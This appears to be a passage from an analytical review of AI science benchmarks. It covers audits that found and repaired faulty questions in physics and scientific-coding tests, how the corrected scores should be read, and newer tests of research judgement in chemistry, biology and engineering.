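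The repairs on CMT-Benchmark sometimes changed both the question and the answer. In one question, the test-taker must pick the true statements from four about the quantum Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which neighbouring spins tend to align and an outside field pulls them sideways. The reference answer was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). According to (c), the correlation between two spins falls to zero with distance when a second field acts along the direction of alignment. But that field gives every spin a non-zero average, so the correlation levels off at the square of that average. The model was right to reject (c) as written, and (b) is true when the second field is absent. The reviewer added the missing assumptions, replaced the correlation in (c) with one that subtracts the averages, and made (a), (b) and (c) the correct answer. The repaired question is fairer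 but easier, because the test-taker no longer has to notice the problem with (c).

### Scores before and after the corrections

On the four tests where they reviewed only failures, Ansari and colleagues dropped every defective question they found. On the other two, they repaired the defective questions they could, 29 of 30 in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of 21 in CritPt. They then reran the models and used a model grader for every test. The scores are averages over four attempts (mean@4), except for the original CritPt scores, which come from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis and are averages over five attempts.

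| Test | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2% | 39.5 → 87.6% | 46.5 → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6% | 7.5 → 84.8% | 11.3 → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1% | 78.3 → 87.8% | 86.5 → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7% | 47.0 → 75.7% | 41.0 → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2% | 53.5 → 85.2% | 50.5 → 78.1% |
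| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5% | 28.6 → 78.2% | 17.7 → 54.6% |

In each corrected test, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the questions at least once in four attempts (pass@4). Its pass@4 on HLE-Physics was 91.4%, almost 13 points above its average score on that test, which means many of its failed attempts were on questions it solved in another attempt.

Ansari and colleagues describe the tests as nearly saturated, which is true only of the best models. On the corrected CritPt, three open models scored 66.7% (Kimi K3), 40.3% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 28.2% (Qwen3.8-27B). The corrected version separates models well, and weaker ones fail most of the problems even after the corrections.

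### How far to trust the corrected scores

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.28% to 78.66% after the audit only because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 95.5 to about 91. Removing questions that nobody can answer properly is legitimate, but the validity of the new score depends on whether the 86 discarded questions were defective.

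For the four tests where only failures were reviewed, physics PhD students labelled the questions, and each could see a preliminary review written by an AI. Two reviewers might therefore agree because both followed the same suggestion. Still, they gave different labels to 24 of the 84 HLE-Physics questions that two people reviewed, and in 13 of these cases one said benchmark error and the other model error. A third review settled each dispute. If all 13 had been model errors, the retained set would have grown to at most 129 questions and GPT-5.6-Sol's score would have fallen to about 71%. That is still far above 47%, so these disputes alone do not undermine the result. The calculation does not cover cases where both reviewers were wrong, or the 14 questions that only one person reviewed.

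The selection also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. The retained HLE-Physics set contains all 104 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had solved at least once in the audit run, plus 12 that it had failed. A defective question stayed in the set if its answer key happened to match GPT's answer, but the reviewers would have removed it if the key matched Gemini's answer and not GPT's. The corrected ranking of the models on this test is therefore less reliable than the general rise in scores.

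More importantly, nobody reviewed the 252 answers that the graders accepted. Some could be wrong answers that matched a faulty reference or got past a lenient grader. In CMT-Benchmark, where reviewers checked everything, defects are common even in questions that a model gets "right". Many of these defects may be harmless because the model guessed the convention the question's writer intended. Reviewing a random sample of the accepted answers would give an estimate of how many are harmful.

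CMT-Benchmark provides the cleanest comparison because the grader and the model's tools were the same before and after the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 26 points. Only one question was removed, which can explain little more than one of those points, so the repaired questions and reference answers must account for nearly all the rest.

On CritPt, by contrast, GPT-5.6-Sol already scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges before any repairs, so the repairs and the two exclusions account for only about five points of the rise from 32.3%. Leaving out the other 14 challenges cannot explain the rest. If the model had failed all 14, it would still have scored 66% on the full 70, about twice the original figure.

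Most of the increase probably comes from the grading or the reference answers, as Ansari and colleagues also think. Tools might explain some of it, since GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 could run code and use other tools in the audit but may not have had the same tools in Artificial Analysis's runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. It would have scored 42% even with no credit for the 16 missing challenges.

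The reference answers are the weak point in the CritPt result. The official ones are private, so a single reviewer solved each challenge from scratch and could use AI tools. If a reviewer relied on a model similar to the one under test, both could make the same mistake, and the grader would mark it correct. A comparison with the official answers would show whether this happened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a separate correction of CritPt. Anthropic had experts rewrite 31 problem statements that were ambiguous or incomplete or contained typing errors, and used its model Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader. Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts, according to Ansari and colleagues. The agreement is encouraging, although Anthropic was testing its own model, and the questions, grader and number of attempts all differed.

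### Errors in the rest of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) kept only questions that leading models had failed, which helps to explain why so many of its questions are faulty. This makes the test hard, but it also concentrates mistakes, because a model that gives the right answer still fails a question whose reference answer is wrong.

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, that models never match those answers, and that they solve 80% of the sound questions. Of every 100 submissions, a filter that removes the questions models solve keeps all five defective questions and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so the defective share rises from 5% to 21%. This share increases further as models improve, because they solve more of the sound questions and the filter removes them.

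Careful checking could have caught many of these errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who vetted the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. The article reports that a 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse, using both human and AI checks, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published literature or were misleading in light of it. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

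For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), experts and models checked all 2,500 questions and their answers. Only 668 questions (27%) passed without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the defective questions, and other experts chose or combined these repairs, producing 1,143 corrected questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain" because the experts could not establish whether they were sound.

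One correction concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the hole it leaves behind in a semiconductor. In a very thin material, the binding energy at level n is R/(n − ½)², where R is a constant. If the binding energy at the first level is 2 eV, then R = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 eV, and the binding energy at the third level is 0.5/6.25 = 0.08 eV. The original solution confused the binding energy with two other energies and got a negative R, which makes no physical sense.

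The corrections raised models' scores by about 8 to 12 points on the full set of text questions. On items whose question or answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, no more than its rivals.

The corrected answers may be biased towards those models tend to give, because models proposed some of the corrections with access to earlier model answers. That might explain why models whose original scores on the full test ranged from 20% to 40% were only about nine points apart on the corrected questions. Experts made the final decisions, so this bias is possible but not demonstrated.

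Physics was especially difficult to verify. Among the physics questions that failed the initial check, reviewers found only 30% of the problem statements valid and were uncertain about most of the others. The Yale reviewers, by contrast, gave every rejected HLE-Physics question a definite label. They were specialists who matched questions to their fields, so they may have been able to decide more cases, but the difference is a reason to treat the exact number of defects with caution.

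### SciCode and its tests

Running a model's code avoids disputes about how to write an answer, but the stored results used to check its output can be just as faulty. SciCode is a widely used test of research programming in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. In July 2026 the top models had nearly the same scores, with Claude Fable 5 at 60%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 at 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56%, the same as its predecessor. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) traced this ceiling to faults in the test.

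Each SciCode problem is a chain of subproblems, about 4.5 on average, that the model solves by writing Python functions. A program compares their output with stored values. The model solves the main problem only if every subproblem passes, so one faulty stored value can make a correct solution fail. Hu and colleagues reviewed all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. They repaired 64 of the problems and dropped the other because its description does not determine a unique answer. Of the 263 defects, 192 could cause the test to reject a correct solution, and these affected 58 of the 64 repaired problems.

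Most of these defects are hard to spot without knowing the science. The most common kind, with 77 cases, is a stored answer that assumes a convention the question doesn't specify, as in the Kitaev problem. One test required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which is stricter than rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic allow. Another depended on the exact sequence of random numbers in a simulation of a helium atom. The corrected test accepts any program that computes an average energy close enough to the true value.

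Hu and colleagues ran 12 models from 2026 on both versions with the same procedure. Accuracy rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on subproblems and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 58.2% to 98.3% on subproblems and from 23.4% to 92.2% on whole problems. A whole problem counts as solved only if every step passes, so errors in the test lower whole-problem scores more than subproblem scores, as a model's own errors do. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98.3% of steps would solve about 93% of problems at 4.5 steps each, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.2%.

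The corrections also changed the ranking. Seed 2.1 Pro, from ByteDance, ranked first on whole problems before the corrections and sixth after them. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two problems to eight. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

All the reviewers were co-authors of the paper, and nobody outside the group has confirmed that the repaired problems are as hard as the originals. The reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient and tightened eight, but there may be more. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) applied an automatic checker to SciCode programs, and it flagged 36% of those labelled correct. A reading of 20 flags found code that departed from the instructions, instructions that contradicted each other, and tests too weak to distinguish different outputs. The study did not establish which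 flags pointed to real defects.

### Mistakes that remained after the corrections

Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions in the corrected tests that GPT-5.6-Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. Nineteen were in HLE-Physics, and in many of those the model recalled the relevant physics but made an error at a later stage.

The model sometimes answered a slightly different question from the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams in quantum field theory. The model correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals and reported 35/384 instead of 192. In a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, it used the wavelength despite an instruction to leave it out.

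In other cases the model failed to account for a possibility that the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question covers a range of values for t, which measures how easily electrons hop between sites, and the range includes zero. At zero, electrons cannot move, so the material cannot be a superconductor. The model considered this limit but still accepted the claim that the system is superconducting, apparently because the electrons could form pairs.

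The model also used correct results where they did not apply. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments keeps following the original path. The model used this rule to work out where the fragments land, but the rule only relates their positions at the same moment, and fragments can land at different times. In another problem, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a published paper that calculated a related but different quantity.

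These are errors in applying knowledge, such as relying on a remembered stability condition for a scheme that is never stable. They are also rare. On the four tests where reviewers checked the failures, they found only 12 model errors among 502 questions, though some accepted answers could also be wrong.

In the corrected SciCode results, models still do much better when given an expert-written background text with the relevant theory. Without it, accuracy on whole problems fell from 90.6% to 65.6% for GPT-5.5, from 87.5% to 51.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 78.1% to 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Hu and colleagues studied 31 subproblems that at least two of these three models solved only with the background.

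Some failures came from missing facts. In one problem, light bounces straight back from a layered material. Its momentum changes from k to −k, so it transfers 2k, but the models used k. Other failures occurred in long derivations. For a row of tiny particles held by laser beams, the three models gave three different wrong formulas for the energy. One omitted the stiffness of the laser trap, another left out a shift in the particles' frequencies, and the third counted the stiffness twice. Some programs used the right method but made bookkeeping errors.

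One failure involved a finite-element method for flows like the drifting dye in the stability example. The problem gives an unusual version of the equations, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version without mentioning the change. When the background text repeated the unusual equations next to the coding task, the models used them. Recall interfered with application here, even though the prompt already contained everything the models needed. A test of only their recall of the standard method would have given them full marks.

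Solving well-defined problems is also different from doing physics research. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents like those that had succeeded in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress and fully solved none of the problems. The researchers mention this only briefly, so it is hard to judge how difficult the problems were. They note that physics requires choosing suitable assumptions and models, which are already given in a closed question.

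### Earlier claims that models cannot apply knowledge

Low scores on tests such as SciCode and CritPt were some of the best evidence that models know far more science than they can use. That evidence is mostly gone for the leading models of 2026, which apply graduate-level physics and write research code correctly most of the time when a problem is well-posed and has a definite answer.

The same errors probably made the gap between recall and application look too wide in general, because faulty marking lowers scores more on applied tasks than on recall questions. A multiple-choice question can have a wrong key, as the printed example from CFDLLMBench does, but grading it only requires matching a letter. An applied task leaves more room for unstated conventions, over-strict tolerances and unusual notation, and one defect can cause a whole chain of correct steps to be marked wrong.

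This does not show that older models were better than their scores suggest. Neither Ansari and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Qwen3.8-27B scored only 28.2% on the corrected CritPt, which shows that a weaker model can fail sound questions. The 14% score for simulation code in CFDLLMBench came from models of the 2024 generation, and that benchmark's prompts and reference programs may have flaws like SciCode's. Specialists would need to review the rejected programs one at a time to find out how many were correct.

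## Tasks taken from working scientists and engineers

Every problem on the corrected physics and programming tests is well-posed and has a definite answer. Professional problems are often less clear-cut. A laboratory image may be ambiguous, one drug candidate may be stronger but less stable than another, and many different designs may meet the same engineering specification. Models do worse on tests built from problems like these. Sometimes they fail to apply what they know, but in other cases the question doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

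### Questions from research projects

Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, doubt that perfect scores on general science questions would make a model ready for research, just as top marks in coursework don't make someone a good researcher. They built a benchmark, Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), from projects that interest specialists. Panels in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke these projects into recurring scenarios, such as working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. The benchmark has 1,125 questions across 43 scenarios, with at least five questions in each.

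Scripts generated many of the questions from entries in open data sets, and chemistry software computed some of the reference answers. Experts wrote the other questions, and a panel had to agree that each question was valid and its answer correct. The answers are short or multiple choice, so a program can mark them.

GPT-5 answered 86% of GPQA's hardest questions correctly. On SDE, it scored 75% in materials science, 69% in biology and 60% in both chemistry and physics, and no other model in the study did much better in any field. However, factors other than the ability to apply knowledge also affect this difference of 11 to 26 points. GPQA has four options per question, so correcting for chance lowers 86% to 81%. Some SDE questions come from existing tests, including GPQA. Others are questions most chemists could not answer without software, such as inferring the spin state of a metal compound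 from its structure alone.

The spread of scores within a field is more informative than the average. GPT-5 averaged 60% in chemistry, but it scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a target molecule to simpler starting materials) and 23% on finding structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. A chemist who relied on the average would trust the model too little with retrosynthesis and far too much with NMR spectra.

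One scenario tests Lipinski's rule of five, which predicts whether the body can absorb a drug taken by mouth from the molecule's weight, its solubility in fat and the number of places where it can form hydrogen bonds. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged 65% of 20 molecules correctly, while DeepSeek-R1, which shares the same base model but reasons in writing, got all 20 right. The rule is standard textbook material, so V3.1 probably knew it but miscounted when applying it. More reasoning did not help much in every field, though. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high added seven points in chemistry but changed scores in the other three fields by two points or less.

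### Failures that models share

GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from four different companies but tended to succeed and fail on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of them was above 0.8. All four made the same mistake on four of the 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links. Taking a majority vote among the models would therefore not help much.

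Song and colleagues then collected the two questions in each scenario that the top models missed most often. Standard models scored below 12% on these 86 questions. GPT-5 Pro, which costs 12 times as much as GPT-5, did much better and solved nine that every other model missed.

Song and colleagues suspect that the models fail on the same questions because their training data is similar. Wrong reference answers would produce the same pattern, and selecting questions that the best models miss raises the share with wrong reference answers, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. The nine questions that only GPT-5 Pro solved must be answerable, but specialists would need to recheck the others before anyone could treat them as evidence of a common weakness.

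### Whole projects

SDE also has eight projects in which the model repeatedly proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations. A program scores them, and a selection rule sends the best ones back to the model for the next round. Unlike the questions, the projects require the model to decide what to try next, keep track of earlier results and abandon approaches that aren't working.

In one project, the model searches 1.37 million transition metal complexes (a metal atom with smaller molecules attached) for the one with the highest polarisability, which is how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best complex within 100 proposals. A hundred random picks would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it. However, none of the models did well on the questions about predicting the properties of such complexes.

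Song and colleagues conclude that a sense of the right direction and some luck can make up for imprecise knowledge. The scores returned after each round probably help too, as error messages helped the OpenFOAM agents. A model with only a rough idea of what makes a complex polarisable can use the scores to refine that idea.

In retrosynthesis, by contrast, models that did well on single steps struggled to produce valid multi-step routes and could not beat older, specialised programs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 often wrote molecules in invalid notation partway through a route, although they could write the notation well enough elsewhere. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, did best of the language models. These projects used simulations and other programs instead of laboratory work. The researchers also tried only one search strategy, so a different set-up might have changed the models'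 ranking.

### An olympiad track and a research track

FrontierScience has an olympiad track and a research track, so it appears to directly measure the gap between hard textbook-style problems and research. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), 42 former medallists and national coaches helped create the olympiad track, which has 100 public short-answer problems. Forty-five scientists contributed to the research track, which has 60 public problems of the kind a PhD scientist might meet during a project. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad track and 25% on the research track.

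The olympiad problems are difficult, but they contain the information needed to solve them. One sample problem follows a chain of reactions to a compound called B4, which forms when a salt reacts with nitric acid. B4 has two carbon atoms, no hydrogen and a molar mass of 300 g/mol. Two carbons contribute 24 g/mol and six nitro groups (NO₂) contribute the other 276, so B4 is hexanitroethane. It then loses two nitro groups as N₂O₄, leaving tetranitroethylene.

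In the research track, GPT-5 grades each answer out of ten points, using a rubric written for that problem. An answer counts as correct if it earns at least seven points, so the 25% may understate performance. A model that earned each of ten one-point items independently 54% of the time would reach seven points on only about 25% of the problems.

Some of the points also seem to depend on recall. In a sample chemistry problem, the solver must explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel dye affects its properties, and which method of synthesis makes the change possible. The rubric gives a point for describing a reaction driven by thiolates (sulphur compounds) and explaining why potassium or caesium ions work differently from sodium in it. The problem mentions neither thiolates nor these ions. Someone who has read the original work can easily earn a point that an excellent chemist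 who hasn't read it would have to guess at, which is close to the reverse of what a research test should measure.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *FrontierScience* that the rubrics follow the whole process of solving a task, which is an advantage over checking only the final answer. OpenAI also found that the failed answers included errors of logic, calculation and fact. But it discarded some tasks that its own models had solved, and it gives no expert score for either track, though it quotes an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA, which shows how hard those questions are for people.

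### Designs that a simulator checks

Engineering designs can be tested without a reference answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li et al., 2025) presents EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine areas, including control systems, structures, robotics and analogue circuits. A model submits parameters or code, and a program runs them through engineering software such as a circuit simulator or a finite-element package. Images are included in 23 of the tasks.

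Controlling the temperature of a heated tank is an example of a task with no single right answer. Suppose the tank takes 100 seconds to respond to its heater, and the controller sets the heating to k times the difference between the wanted and actual temperatures. In suitable units, the response time drops to 100/(1 + k) seconds, and the temperature falls short of the wanted change by a fraction 1/(1 + k). A response within 10 seconds requires k to be at least 9, and an error of at most 5% requires it to be at least 19. If the heater can deliver at most 30 units for a one-degree change, k can be at most 30, so any value from 19 to 30 is acceptable. The arithmetic is simple, but the engineer has to notice that the error limit is stricter than the speed limit and that the heater also limits k.

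OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models and settings in the study, at 34%. It passed 63% of the robotics tasks and 24% of the mechanical ones. No model passed any of the five analogue circuit tasks in three attempts. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score far higher.

Contributors to EngDesign had to supply a working design for each task, and reviewers checked it, so low scores cannot mean that the tasks have no solution. This makes EngDesign better evidence of a failure to apply knowledge than most of the other tests. But an ordinary engineer might not find a working design without a simulator. Circuit designers normally start from approximate formulas and then adjust transistor sizes over many simulations, whereas the models had to commit to a design before anyone simulated it. Guo and colleagues give no pass rate for engineers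 working under the same conditions.

### Drug chemistry

In 2026 OpenAI published several tests of research work in the life sciences. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes expert-written tasks that involve incomplete evidence and conflicting results, and *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of judgement on ambiguous data in computational biology. Two more tests followed in November, and their results are the most informative about how well the strongest models performed by then.

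OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, which covers reading molecular structures, interpreting results and choosing compounds to test next. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), the benchmark has 99 problems from 117 papers and patents. Most recreate a moment in a real project, giving the model the target protein, the compounds made so far and some of the experimental results. The model gets one attempt at each problem, without tools.

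GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit. The breakdown in Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, is much less even:

| Part of the test | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Assembling molecular structures | 95.4% |
| Ranking and selecting compounds | 50.4% |
| Predicting properties | 47.0% |
| All parts, including explanations | 84.5% |

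If the total is a weighted average of the parts, ranking and prediction can account for at most about 31% of the credit, since a larger share would put the total below 84.5% even with full marks on everything else. The overall score therefore mostly reflects structures and explanations. OpenAI considers the benchmark close to saturation, which is true of those parts but not of the decisions about compounds.

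Assembling molecular structures is no longer much of a problem. In one task, the model has to join a given core to two side groups so that the molecule keeps an 18-atom ring. This requires keeping careful track of which atoms are joined, but no judgement. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, producing a 15-atom ring, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna left the molecule in two unconnected pieces.

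A task about PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers want to block, is much less clear-cut. The model must predict how strongly three related compounds block PRMT5 inside cells, how easily they cross cell barriers and how fast liver enzymes break them down. The task omits the experimental results, which showed that compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barriers more easily and lasted longer. Which compound is better depends on what the project needs most.

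The original researchers had to make and measure these compounds because they could not predict the results reliably. A score of 47% on predicting properties might therefore be close to what the evidence allows, or far below what a good medicinal chemist would manage. It is hard to tell which, because the published comparisons are between models. OpenAI also cannot exclude the possibility that models saw the source papers in training, in which case their true predictive ability would be lower than 47%.

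### Gels, colonies and real instruments

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw data. Tests that use figures from published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because scientists choose their clearest images for publication. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), from the Chinese magazine DeepTech深科技, the tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The data include gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings. The model has to read the data, notice errors and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

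GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the credit and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on the physics tests corrected in the Yale audit, earned 58.2% on MedChemBench. Solving graduate-level physics problems evidently does not make a model reliable at interpreting a gel. But the next generation of models gained about 25 points on both of OpenAI's tests, so the gap is shrinking quickly.

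Two of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes show the kinds of error that remain. In a colony-counting task, it misread the image, missing some colonies and counting empty spots as others, and its total was about 12% too high. In the other task, it had to pick out the right colony using colony PCR, a quick test that copies a stretch of DNA from each colony and sorts the copies by length on a gel. A colony that has taken up a new gene typically produces a longer copy, which appears as a band in a different place. GPT-6 Astra correctly told the two band patterns apart but failed to connect them to the design of the experiment, so it matched them to the wrong experimental identities and chose the wrong colony.

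In another test published the same week, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), seven models controlled two automated laboratories through 4,079 real experiments. They mostly mixed solutions to reach a target colour or acidity, usually with 12 tries per target. GPT 5.5 scored 90.7 on optimisation in simulation and 16.5 on the real equipment. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met the strict standard. It is unclear how often a chemist or an ordinary optimisation program would have succeeded within 12 tries, so these results don't show how much of the failure is due to the models.

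The clearest failures came when the researchers secretly introduced an error into the liquid handling. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed. Any model would agree in a written exam that data from a miscalibrated instrument should be kept separate, but Claude kept mixing data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered.

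### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes 20 tasks drawn from the unpublished records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, the agent receives everything that existed at a certain point in a project and must recommend what to do next. Biologists checked the tasks. Each recommendation is graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that reflect what the laboratory decided.

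GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Together, the five agents in the study succeeded in 47% of attempts at criteria that involve identifying what something is, compared with 21% for criteria that involve choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Nearly half of the 406 criteria were not met by any agent.

Reilly and colleagues then tested whether it was possible to get those decisions right. They picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. The model got all five right.

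In one of these tasks, a compound that kills cells quickly switches on NF-κB, a protein that controls many genes, but nobody had tested whether this causes the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. The added instruction was to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the model's score on the task rose from 20% to 75%. In another task, all five agents chose a DNA sample because its main peak was at a greater fragment length, and ignored a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside the peak. A reminder to judge the whole curve corrected this, but the total score rose only from 35% to 40%.

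Each hinted task was run only once, so some of the decisions could have changed by chance. But even if a second attempt without a hint had succeeded half the time, all five would have changed only about 3% of the time. However, the hints supplied the principle that the task was meant to test, separating causes from bystanders, so the model only had to follow it. The result is good evidence that the models had the biological knowledge, but weak evidence that they could have chosen well without the hints.

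The reference answer is also only one laboratory's decision, which may have been based partly on cost or the materials it had on hand. The researchers work at Gamow Labs, which offers to produce such tasks for AI developers and so has a commercial interest in finding a gap. They state that only human experts choose experiments reliably today, but they did not test any human experts on the tasks.

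### Questions that the evidence may not settle

These tests differ in how firmly the supplied information fixes the answer.

| Test | What it needs beyond textbook problems | Can the information leave the answer open? |
|---|---|---|
| SDE questions | Interpreting spectra and other research data | Sometimes, without software |
| FrontierScience, research track | Open-ended analysis, recent literature | Yes, if the rubric expects unstated details |
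| EngDesign | Choosing what to calculate, balancing requirements | No, a working design exists |
| MedChemBench | Weighing competing properties | Often, for predictions and choices |
| BioBasicsBench | Reading raw images, spotting bad data | Sometimes, and recognising this is part of the test |
| LabBench | Setting priorities | Possibly, since laboratories can reasonably differ |
| SciPredict | Forecasting measurements | Often |

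*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these benchmarks with a reported score for professionals on the same questions. It uses 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025, so that the models would not have seen the results. Each task describes the set-up and the measurements, and the model has to predict the outcome. Writing and checking the tasks took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

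The 15 models scored between 14% and 26%, and a separate group of experts scored about 20%. The best model did slightly better than the experts, but without this human baseline its 26% would look like a serious failure to apply scientific knowledge.

As expected, models generally did best on multiple-choice questions, worse on free-form answers and worst on numerical ones. But each experiment has only one format, and an exact value is harder to predict than the direction of an effect, so the drop does not measure how much the answer options help.

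Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background knowledge that experts had gathered from earlier studies. This raised accuracy by about three points on average, much less than tutorials added for Claude Opus 4.6 on the OpenFOAM tasks. The models often did worse when they wrote their own background notes, and adding those notes to the experts' material usually lowered accuracy too. So missing facts explain only part of the models' errors, and the models were poor judges of which facts mattered.

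The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. If all the questions were of these two kinds, an average accuracy of 20% would require a share x of predictable ones satisfying 0.80x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.20, which gives x = 0.2. On this rough estimate, the information supplied would settle the outcome in only about one question in five, and a low score on the others is weak evidence about anyone's ability to apply knowledge.

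The models' ratings, by contrast, did not track their accuracy, which stayed at about 20% whether they rated an outcome as predictable or not. This weakness matters to a laboratory deciding which forecasts to trust and which experiments to run. However, Sehwag and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with the models' own ratings, so the result doesn't show how the models did on the questions that experts found predictable. A score well below 80% on those questions would mean the models were failing to use knowledge that was sufficient for the task. A score of about 80% would mean most of their errors were on experiments whose results nobody could have foreseen.
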